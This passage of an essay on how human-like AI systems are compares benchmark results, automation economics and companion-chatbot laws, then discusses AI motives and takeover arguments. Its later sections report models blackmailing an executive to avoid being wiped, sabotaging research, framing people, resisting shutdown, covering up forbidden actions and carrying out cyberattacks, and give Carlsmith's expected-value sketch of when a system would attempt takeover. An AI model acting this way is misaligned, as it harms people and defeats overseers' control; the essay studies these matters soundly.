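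For physical work, the paradox still largely holds in late 2026. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) observes that virtually all visible progress in AI has been in work done inside a computer. The public can't try out a robot as it could ChatGPT. Companies show videos instead, and a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts. In March, Il Post's *Una cosa che i robot proprio non sanno fare* (2026) gave folding laundry as its example of something robots really can't do. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes humanoid robots making beds and fetching water in a care home, much like the care robot that Brooks proposed as a test, but the scene is imagined and set in 2036. Driverless taxis are an exception, though they have the advantage that they should never touch anything except the road.

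For tasks done on a screen, the paradox has weakened a great deal. ARC Prize designs puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on each of the first two sets, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports. But the third set, ARC-AGI-3, puts the system in an unfamiliar environment without instructions, so it must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Both were among the best models available that spring.

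By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software. With software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, it reached 99.9%. Much of the remaining weakness was therefore in what the model could carry over between steps, and it was fixed without changing the model itself. AGI Society reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Within a few months, a machine had come to outdo most people at a task that had been easy for people and nearly impossible for machines.

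### A research institute's own work

Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, so they can miss weaknesses that matter at work. The research group Epoch AI therefore tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and people graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task to a model.

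*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in the October round. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgment. Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their overall scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks are almost the same. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also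 rated their own work above better work by people.

People have all of these failings. In experiments published in 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins taught people a roundabout way to measure water with three jars, and many kept using it on later problems that had a much shorter solution. Herbert Simon argued that people generally accept the first option that is good enough. Many authors also overrate their own drafts. In one of Epoch's examples from October, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which is similar to a mistake many research students have made.

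The way the failings persist seems less human. A new employee told that a chart was cluttered would probably do better the next week. A model whose developers haven't given it a way to store the lesson will start the next chart exactly as it started the last, and the zero for memory in the table above reflects this. Epoch could test how human-like the failings themselves are by grading new employees on the same tasks and checking whether they lose marks in the same places.

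Some comparisons also set a very high human standard. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. That is well short of what a successful research team achieves, but most human attempts to invent a better method also fail and go unpublished.

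### A quarter of a million childhoods

One reason to expect an unusual pattern of abilities is that models learn from such different experience. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on as little language as a child gets, sets its limit at 100 million words. That is roughly the most a child hears by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, a typical figure for English, this comes to 27 trillion words:

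27,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 270,000

A child who heard language at the usual rate would need about 3.5 million years to take in as much as a model does in training. So it is not surprising that a model knows more facts than any person, or that it can be excellent at mathematics but worse than a child at recognizing rhymes.

The ratio applies only to language. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes alone as the largest language models had from text. Children also handle the objects they see. On this view, Moravec's paradox is partly due to differences in practice, since people have written down an enormous amount of mathematics for models to learn from but have never needed to describe how a towel feels when it starts to slip.

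More varied training might reduce these differences, but others exist because AI systems are software. Every surgeon has to spend years learning to operate, whereas developers can copy a trained model exactly and run as many copies as their chips allow. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

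Copies of one model also share the same weaknesses, whereas in a team of a hundred people, someone can usually do what the others can't. Adding more copies therefore makes the group faster without making its abilities more even. Developers can mix models from several companies, but *Agents' Last Exam* suggests that those models may have similar weaknesses.

### Is there a ladder at all?

Some critics think the comparison rests on a mistaken view of intelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, and that animals surpass people on some of them. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts. Kelly therefore objects to treating intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and machines on course to pass them. He concludes that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

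In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), Yampolskiy argues that humans are not general intelligences, although researchers often use "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" interchangeably. People are good at the tasks their bodies and surroundings demanded, but there are others they can't do at all. For example, no human can read a QR code by eye, though any phone can. An AI system that matched people exactly would have to share their limits, while a truly general one could do much that people can't.

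Kelly's conclusion goes too far. People who score well on one test tend to score well on others, and the pattern is even stronger among models, so a single number summarises a good deal about either. A system that beat people on every dimension would also be more capable than they are, however the dimensions were weighted. No system has done that so far, since the models that outdo most mathematicians at mathematics can't fold shirts.

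The rest of the objection makes resemblance less likely. Because ability has many dimensions, a system may pass the human level in arithmetic decades before it does so in conversation, and in conversation long before it does so in laundry. Its abilities may never all match a person's at the same time, because the first will be far ahead by the time the last catches up. A system that improved step by step would have to pass through a human-like stage only if ability were a single scale.

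### Do developers even out the profile?

A natural reply is that comparing AI systems with people shows developers where the systems are weak, and developers then fix those weaknesses. The history of ARC-AGI supports this, as do results on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects, including architecture and animation, to a standard that a paying client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completes 15.8%.

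The scores from Hendrycks and colleagues are more mixed. GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities, and GPT-5 on only one. But the standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 to 3.1 points, because GPT-5 improved a lot in some areas and not at all in others. Relative to the model's average score, this spread fell by almost half, so whether the abilities became more even depends on the measure.

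As models improve, the scale will also make their abilities look more even than they are. A model can't score more than 10 for mathematics, whether it can pass a school examination or prove a famous conjecture. If developers gave a model that could prove such a conjecture a good memory and better eyesight, it might score 10 for everything, just like a well-educated adult, even though its mathematics was far beyond any adult's. Fixing weaknesses in this way leads to a system that is at least human-level everywhere but still has an inhuman combination of abilities.

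There are signs of specialisation as well. Krakauer found that on four benchmarks, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length. The later group had only four models, so this is weak evidence. More recently, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index but scored 164 for software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The question remains open even for the newest models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

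Developers also have little reason to fix every weakness. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, introduce a benchmark that covers fields such as chip design, finance and biology and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven across the economy and will become more so, and that tests of the best models should concentrate on the work where those models are most valuable. A developer who followed that advice would keep improving models at work where they are already valuable, and might never fix weaknesses such as rhyming.

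## Do customers, companies and laws favour human-like AI?

Developers who ignore a model's trouble with rhymes but spend months on its trouble with spreadsheets are responding to commercial demand. Premise 3 attributes their human standard to the lack of any other example of intelligence, but many companies would choose that standard even if they had other intelligent species to copy, because their customers are people, and so are the workers whose wages they hope to save. These commercial reasons don't all favour the same kind of resemblance. An employer wants invoices processed correctly, whereas someone who wants company cares how the system talks.

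### The Turing Trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) explains why machines that replace people appeal to so many companies. Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, calls replacing people with AI "automation" and contrasts it with "augmentation", in which a machine lets people do something they couldn't do before. Both increase what an hour of work produces. But an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, and nothing for a worker whom a machine has made unnecessary. The trap in the title is that workers whom machines can replace lose bargaining power and then political influence, so they may never win back a share of the gains.

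Brynjolfsson also thinks automation creates less value. If the mythical craftsman Daedalus had built machines to do every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and cheap pots. But their health and living standards would still have been far below today's. Most of the value created since then came from goods and services that did not exist in ancient times.

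Researchers like to copy human abilities because an existing ability proves that the task is possible. Inventing a task that neither people nor machines have done is harder, and riskier for a graduate student. Premise 3 is therefore a matter of convenience, since other targets exist but human ones are easier to specify. Managers can replace a person with a machine in a single task without reorganising anything, and then compare the two directly. They also have a financial reason to do so, because wages are the largest cost in almost every company's budget.

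American tax law also makes it more attractive to replace workers with machines. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, and a firm without employees pays no payroll tax. Such differences can distort a firm's decisions. Suppose, hypothetically, that a worker and a machine could do the same job for $100,000 a year before tax, and that tax adds 25% to the cost of the worker but only 5% to the cost of the machine. The worker would then cost the firm $125,000 and the machine $105,000. Even if the machine's pre-tax price were $119,000, the firm would still choose it, although the worker would cost $19,000 less before tax.

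Brynjolfsson would end the tax advantage of capital over labour rather than slow technology down, and he sees a case for taxing wages less than capital income. He also wants governments to provide or subsidise training, because a company that trains its workers may lose them to a competitor.

He calls the systems he worries about "human-like" rather than "human-level" because intelligence has many dimensions. But workers lose bargaining power to any machine that delivers the same results, whatever its method. The power loom, for example, replaced weavers without resembling them. The incentives he describes therefore favour human-level results on existing tasks, and give employers no reason to want machines with human habits or motives.

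Figures since 2025 show both automation and augmentation, in proportions that depend on the customer. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task (automation) or works on it with the model (augmentation). In September 2025 the company reported that automation made up 77% of use by businesses that had built Claude into their own software. In the ordinary Claude app the split was about even, and in November 2025 augmentation led by 52% to 45%. Anthropic defines augmentation more broadly than Brynjolfsson does, since it includes going back and forth over a draft that the user could have written alone.

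Some of the tests that developers face favour replacing workers even more strongly. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's tests on tasks from its own staff both measure how well a system does the work by itself. Neither measures how much a system helps a person do the job better. A developer who keeps the variant that scores best on such tests is selecting for systems that replace workers, even if customers would have paid as much for a good assistant.

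### A world made for people

People design stairs, door handles and drop-down menus for human use, and a machine that can use them can work without changes to buildings or software. Many AI agents therefore operate ordinary software through the screen. The agent receives a screenshot, clicks or types, and receives a new screenshot. In 2024, people completed about 72% of the 369 everyday computer tasks in OSWorld, a new benchmark, and the best model completed about 12%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a revised version.

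An AI agent that operates software through a screen has to understand labels written for people. But clicking is a slow way for one program to use another. If the software offers a direct connection, the agent can send commands without looking at a screen, so the pressure to use screens as people do may not last. Supermarkets made a similar change decades ago when they adopted barcodes, which cashiers can't read, instead of waiting for machines that could read price labels.

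Makers of humanoid robots argue the same way for arms, legs and hands. The American company Figure tested its robots for about eleven months at a BMW factory in South Carolina and published its results in November 2025. The robots took sheet-metal parts from a rack and placed them on a fixture for welding. By Figure's count, they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, and contributed to more than 30,000 cars.

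A human-like body is useful mainly in workplaces that nobody has yet rebuilt around machines. To take over a workstation there unchanged, a robot needs roughly a person's reach and grip, but it doesn't need to hold a conversation or feel boredom. Once the parts were in place, conventional robot arms that look nothing like a human welder did the welding. Factories around the world installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, and hardly any of them had a human shape.

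Jobs, too, combine tasks that suit a person. Companies plan their budgets and job descriptions around posts that one person can fill, so a system that can fill a whole post is easier to adopt than one that does a third of it. Brynjolfsson counts 26 tasks that radiologists do besides reading mammograms, such as comforting a worried patient. A developer who wanted to sell a replacement radiologist would need a system that could do them all. This creates some pressure to build AI with the human range of abilities, which current models lack.

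Companies can also divide the work differently instead of building a machine to fill a person's role. Brynjolfsson points out that robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops would have saved a little money, whereas Amazon changed how customers find and buy books. A world made for people therefore favours AI that achieves human-level results using controls designed for people, but only while rebuilding that world costs more than building a machine that fits it.

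### Customers who want company

Customers of companion chatbots pay for a human-like manner. Products such as Replika and Character.AI play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on these products, reports that millions of people use chatbots as friends, mentors and even romantic partners. In a survey that the American charity Common Sense Media published in July 2025, nearly three in four teenagers had used an AI companion.

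China's cabinet called for faster development of companion apps in a 2025 policy document, according to the Chinese legal study *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026).

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users were upset, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers. About a week later the company made GPT-5 warmer, although test scores alone gave it no reason to take either step.

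This attachment was intense, but probably not widespread. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though the figure is lowered by the fact that only paying customers could choose it. OpenAI and outside economists had earlier classed 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role play. Most people use ChatGPT for practical questions, homework or work, though they may still prefer a friendly answer.

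Even people who want a companion may want only some human traits. A human friend is sometimes busy or in a bad mood and expects support in return, while a companion chatbot is available at any hour and never needs a favour. If developers keep whichever variant holds users' attention longest, they may end up with a chatbot more agreeable than any real friend. In that case the correlation *r* between the score and human-like behaviour would start positive and later turn negative.

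### The case against seeming human

Some people in the industry want AI to seem less human. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) as chief executive of Microsoft AI. In it he warns against "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that appear conscious whether or not they are. He fears that people will believe in the illusion so strongly that they campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He proposes, in a passage quoted by Willison, maximising an AI's usefulness "while minimizing markers of consciousness". Such an AI would not claim to feel shame or jealousy, to suffer, or to want a life of its own.

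TechRadar's *AI that seems conscious is coming* reports that Suleyman still wants AI to be a helpful companion. It also quotes him calling the arrival of seemingly conscious AI "inevitable and unwelcome". That seems to conflict with his statement, quoted by PC Gamer, that it will arise "only because some may engineer it". He may mean that the techniques already exist and somebody is bound to use them.

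His claim about engineering is only partly right. Assistants have mentioned their ancestors and seemed to panic during video games, and as far as anyone knows, no engineer intended this. But developers deliberately give chatbots voices, memory of past conversations and a consistent character, which make them seem much more like people.

The remedy has a drawback if AI systems ever do have experiences, because training them not to mention these would remove a possible sign of them. *Seemingly conscious AI is coming* (Suleyman, 2025), a newspaper version of the essay, calls the debate about whether AI can really be conscious a distraction and says the illusion is what matters in the near term. That is a reasonable view of the social risk, but it doesn't address the possible loss of evidence.

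IBM's first principle of AI ethics is that AI must augment human intelligence. The company quotes one of its own experts, Rossi, who takes this to imply that "AI is not like a human being". But whether AI augments people and whether it resembles them are separate choices. A tutor with a warm, human manner can help a pupil do more, and a power loom can replace a weaver without resembling one.

### What the laws require

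Laws on human-like AI mostly concern its manner. Four of them had passed by December 2026, though one had yet to take effect:

| Law | Main rules on human-like manner | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | People must know that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | A notice if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human; extra reminders for minors | Mostly in force since 1 January 2026 |
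| China's interim measures on human-like interaction | A notice for all users; no fostering of dependence; no virtual partners or relatives for minors | In force since 15 July 2026 |
| California's SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Limits on romantic role play, flattery and memory in chatbots for children | Signed 10 September 2026; main duties start 1 July 2027 |

The European rule is the broadest and the least demanding, since a system that complies can be as human-like as its developer wishes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm the August date. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the transparency duty covers humanoid robots and AI agents as well as chatbots and avatars. Another firm, William Fry, notes that the Commission interprets the exception for obvious cases narrowly.

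The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to chatbots that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs over several conversations. It exempts bots that only do customer service. An operator whose chatbot might pass for a person could avoid having to display a notice by making the chatbot less human-like, but the notice is cheaper and probably loses fewer customers. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, most of these duties took effect on 1 January 2026, and annual reports are due from July 2027.

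Notices that a system is an AI address deception, which is different from attachment. The people who mourned GPT-4o presumably knew all along that it was an AI model, so they would have learned nothing from a notice.

China's measures also bar providers from designing services to replace real social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction, and from flattering users to the point of emotional dependence, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. The full text, translated by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), requires a reminder for all users after every two hours of continuous use.

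The highest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for a large company, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service. The measures don't treat a human-like manner as bad in itself. The Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that they encourage providers to expand into companionship for the elderly and care for children. The rules exempt work assistants and customer service that don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

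California's newer law goes further for children. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists its main provisions. Operators become liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against romantic role play, excessive praise, and manipulative replies that encourage reliance and isolate a child from family and friends. By default, chatbots for children will have time limits and limited memory of earlier conversations, which only a parent can change.

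Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to minors before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, according to the official summary reproduced by CalMatters (2026). The law also deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors, but those rules should still apply in December 2026 because California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after they are enacted.

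The limits on memory affect what a chatbot can do as well as how it behaves. Developers have good reason to improve their models' poor memory, but a chatbot that remembers a child's secrets also seems more like a friend. The limits on flattery could make chatbots more like friends, since a real friend sometimes disagrees. None of the four laws requires a system to be less capable overall than people, or to work differently from them internally.

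### By-product or product feature?

Companies can largely choose how human-like an AI's manner is. OpenAI took about a week to make GPT-5 warmer, and since December 2025 it has let ChatGPT's users choose more or less warmth and enthusiasm. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, GPT-4.5 often lost, but giving it a written persona was enough to make it win often.

Making an assistant sound less human gets harder beyond a certain point, because models learn to talk from human writing. For this reason, Anthropic regards resemblance as something that arises without anyone aiming for it. Developers can train an assistant not to mention feelings, but it still has to have learned a good deal about them to write a decent condolence letter. A curt assistant that calls itself software may also work internally in much the same way as a warm one. Customers and regulators who judge a system by its conversation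 would see a large difference between the two, although most of what the models learned from people would be the same.

Companies want human-level results, but would accept them from a system that resembled people in no other way. A firm that wants its invoices processed, for example, doesn't need a system that can make small talk, and will buy whichever one makes the fewest expensive mistakes.

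## Would a human-like AI system also have human-like motives?

A firm that buys the most accurate invoice system has little reason to ask about the system's motives. Motives matter much more once a system works for days without supervision, because they then affect what it does in situations nobody planned for. Sarma and Hay's robot cooked the family pet competently, and a more skilled robot with the same motives would also have cooked it. For alignment, resemblance in motives therefore matters more than resemblance in ability or manner, and it is also the hardest kind to observe.

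### Any goal with any intelligence

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. His best-known illustration is a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people in nearly every field, that wants only to make paperclips. It could understand that its makers never meant it to turn them into paperclips. This would help it predict when they might switch it off, but wouldn't give it a reason to want something else.

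Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. The common objection that a truly intelligent being would see how pointless paperclips are therefore doesn't refute his thesis, since one can accept the thesis and still call the paperclip maker foolish. Bostrom also argues that a system could plan superbly without being able to grasp moral truths, so the thesis could hold even if, as some philosophers believe, anyone who fully grasped those truths would be motivated by them.

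Like the map of possible minds, the thesis is about what could exist and doesn't predict what developers will build. Bostrom thought some predictions were still possible. Competent designers might give a system the goal they intended. A system copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. And nearly any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. Language models are hard to place on this list because they learn from human writing rather than being copied from a brain. Much of the current dispute is about how many human motives they pick up from that writing.

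### Strange drives and a worthless future

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect very few to survive. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, reconstructs the central argument roughly as follows:

1. Current methods will produce systems with a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to high scores in training.
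2. What such a system wants most is a world that people would find practically worthless.
3. A superintelligence could take over the world and then pursue what it wants with great force.
4. Building one with current methods will therefore lead to a practically worthless world.

Yudkowsky and Soares often use natural selection to illustrate premise 1. It favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex, and who invented sweeteners and contraception. An AI system that earns high scores for helping people might likewise acquire drives that only coincided with helping them during training.

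Premise 2 relies on the older idea that human values are fragile when something optimises hard for a slightly wrong version of them. Suppose a good future needs ten ingredients, and its value is the product of the resources that go into each. A system that cares about only nine of them does little harm while it is weak, because people look after the tenth. If it controls everything, it moves all the resources to its nine, and the value falls to zero. The conclusion would be much milder if losing one ingredient reduced the value by only a tenth, but some ingredients seem essential. Yudkowsky's example is boredom, without which a mind might repeat its single best experience for ever.

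The argument also depends on the system wanting power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that among many complicated preferences, at least one will be open-ended, meaning that more matter and energy would always satisfy it a little better. If a system had 20 drives, and each had an independent 10% chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be 88%. Carlsmith objects that the book doesn't show that a system with strange motives must have many of them. It might care about one odd thing, such as its own version of reward.

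### Concepts that evolution could not use

Carlsmith wrote the essay in November 2025, shortly before he joined Anthropic. He doubts premise 1, partly because the comparison with evolution leaves out what a language model learns first. Natural selection couldn't make people want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept of genetic fitness. A language model has read a lot about honesty and helpfulness before anyone trains it to be an assistant, so training can draw on these concepts. A system can still know a concept without caring about it, as Bostrom's paperclip maker does. Carlsmith claims only that a concept is more likely to shape a system's motives if the system already has it.

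He also finds that people who worry about alignment often count the evidence unfairly. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, declared love for a journalist and threatened other users. Anyone who took this as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many later chatbots that didn't behave this way as evidence that it is easier. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, considers most current language models pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average person would, but he remains very worried about future systems.

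Carlsmith observes that when models did misbehave, people could usually understand the goal. The models deceived people or resisted being shut down in order to be helpful, finish a task, or perhaps survive. He had seen no especially worrying case of a system going rogue for a goal that no human could understand, though he warned that this could change fast. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic concluded in its September 2026 assessment of four break-ins by Claude models that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the targets were real. Although the break-ins were not harmless, completing an assigned task is still a motive that people can easily understand.

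Carlsmith concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky and Soares. He thinks it quite plausible that researchers who understood current systems well would find their motives strange, and that this strangeness will persist or get worse in more powerful systems. Apollo Research and OpenAI published some of the models' reasoning from a study of scheming, and it gave him a creepy sense of an alien mind. His main disagreement with their book is about what would follow if AI systems did have strange motives.

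### Safe systems with strange motives

A system needs almost perfect values if people let it run the universe without correction. Yudkowsky calls such a system a "sovereign". Carlsmith thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which is close to what researchers call corrigibility. A system of this second kind can have odd preferences about the distant future as long as it doesn't act on them by taking over.

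Whether it tries to take over depends on more than whether it would like to. Carlsmith considers four things: how content the system is with its best permitted option, how much it wants power, how averse it is to the methods needed, and how much it fears failure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ruling the world is worth 10 points more to a system than its best permitted option, that a failed attempt costs 20, and that its aversion to the methods counts for 5. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt is worth

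10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) − 5

This is positive only when *p* exceeds about 83%. If the aversion counted for more than 10, the system would never try, even if it were certain to succeed. On Carlsmith's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that a takeover would be very easy for a superintelligence. In that case *p* would be close to 1, and there would be so many ways to take over that the system could find one it had no aversion to. Carlsmith doubts that this holds for the less extreme systems people will build first, especially if developers restrict what those systems can do.

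He wants the aversion to apply to actions, not to their long-term results. An honest person in this sense won't lie now even if refusing means telling five lies later. A system with the same attitude to shutdown would accept being switched off today, even if that meant it couldn't follow instructions tomorrow.

Carlsmith acknowledges two main difficulties. A system that won't lie may find a way to take power without lying, a problem known as the nearest unblocked neighbour. Its aversion to lying must also have the right strength. If the aversion is too weak, the system will override it when enough is at stake, but if it is absolute, the system may become too cautious about saying anything false to be useful. Companies make both problems worse when they want agents that pursue results, such as profits, over several years. But an agent that pursues profits because it was told to needn't care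 about them for their own sake, and Carlsmith sees little commercial demand for agents that care about the whole future of the universe.

None of this requires the system to think like a person. Carlsmith compares the task with training a network to pick out pictures of cats. Such networks misclassify adversarial examples that wouldn't fool people, so they seem to recognise cats in a partly alien way. They still get most new pictures right. Picking out the actions that fit a common-sense reading of an instruction may be a similar task. A system with strange motives would behave strangely in *some* situation, but disaster would follow only if that situation occurred in practice and the strange behaviour included a dangerous grab for power. He thinks the book does too little to show that both will happen.

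He qualifies the comparison himself. Systems that might destroy the world need to be far more reliable than image classifiers, and it is harder to predict how a system will handle a new case when its workings are alien. The comparison also assumes that the system isn't deliberately behaving well in tests to mislead its developers, which a cat classifier would never do.

Another difference is that a classifier is given its pictures, whereas a capable agent searches through possible actions. Suppose a system wrongly accepts one forbidden action in 10,000. If it considers 10,000 forbidden actions while looking for the most profitable plan, the chance that it accepts at least one is 63%. The system may also be especially drawn to the actions it wrongly accepts, since actions are often forbidden precisely because they would otherwise be profitable. Carlsmith hopes that if a few copies of a system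 went rogue in unusual situations, the others could help deal with them. That would work only if the others had not run into the same situation, since copies share the same weaknesses.

### Wanting other people's approval

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* that if AI systems do pick up human motives, the desire for approval may be the most important. He thinks the brain has something like the reward in reinforcement learning, and that part of it, which he calls Approval Reward, makes people feel good when someone they are paying attention to seems pleased with them. It also works when they only imagine what a friend or hero would think, which he estimates probably happens thousands of times a day.

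Approval changes how people pursue distant goals. Byrnes thinks someone saving to buy a car in three months usually starts getting a reward at once, because they feel proud of the plan and tell friends about it, or imagine telling them. Approval also explains why people can want sweets while wishing they didn't, and why they often welcome changes in their own values. A system that simply wants to cure cancer would by default resist such changes, because it has a reason to keep wanting a cure until cancer is cured.

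Byrnes thinks ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't produce this kind of pride. If a developer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot visibly followed the rules, Byrnes expects the robot would learn to want someone to notice it following them, and to deceive people when that works better. Human reward differs because it responds to thoughts and plans as well as actions, so people can feel proud or ashamed of an intention that nobody else knows about.

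Byrnes applies this to three kinds of AI. Language models learned to imitate people, so they behave to some extent as though they had Approval Reward. He takes no side on whether this would last as they grew more powerful, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to artificial general intelligence. He expects that to come from systems that learn mainly by reinforcement, which would have no Approval Reward unless programmers added it. Nobody yet knows how to do that, and the systems wouldn't grow up with a human body at human speed in a human society. The third kind is an ideal agent that maximises a fixed measure of value, and he thinks human-like approval can't fit into that framework.

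Today's systems don't fit neatly into any of these groups, because developers train them first on human writing and then with more and more reinforcement learning. If Byrnes is right about the robot, this training could produce a model that talks like someone with a conscience but increasingly acts to obtain a score. He doesn't show how much reinforcement learning that would take, and his account of approval in the brain is a hypothesis.

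### Teaching a model why

Experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) give some idea of how far trained values spread. They concerned a fault that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, an AI agent assigned to serve American interests reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. In other tests, the agent could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

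Across the three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time. The researchers gave copies of it different kinds of extra training:

| Extra training | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
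| Advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice in the last row came from ordinary conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced the dilemma, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. These conversations resembled the test much less than the examples in the other rows did, but training on them achieved the same result with a twenty-eighth as much data as the largest dataset. It also produced the best results on a broader automated check of the model's behaviour, which training on scenarios like the test barely changed.

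The quality of the advice mattered. Claude wrote a first answer, then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this revision, the model made harmful choices 19% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the revised advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. But this reasoning is the explanation the model gives users, which may differ from the process that determines its choice.

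In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, followed by some ordinary conversations. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many of them showed a character setting healthy boundaries or coping with self-criticism. The researchers aren't sure that this psychological content mattered, since any stories about kind AI systems might have worked. The improvement survived further reinforcement learning, but that training aimed at harmless behaviour. As they acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the rewards favoured cheating.

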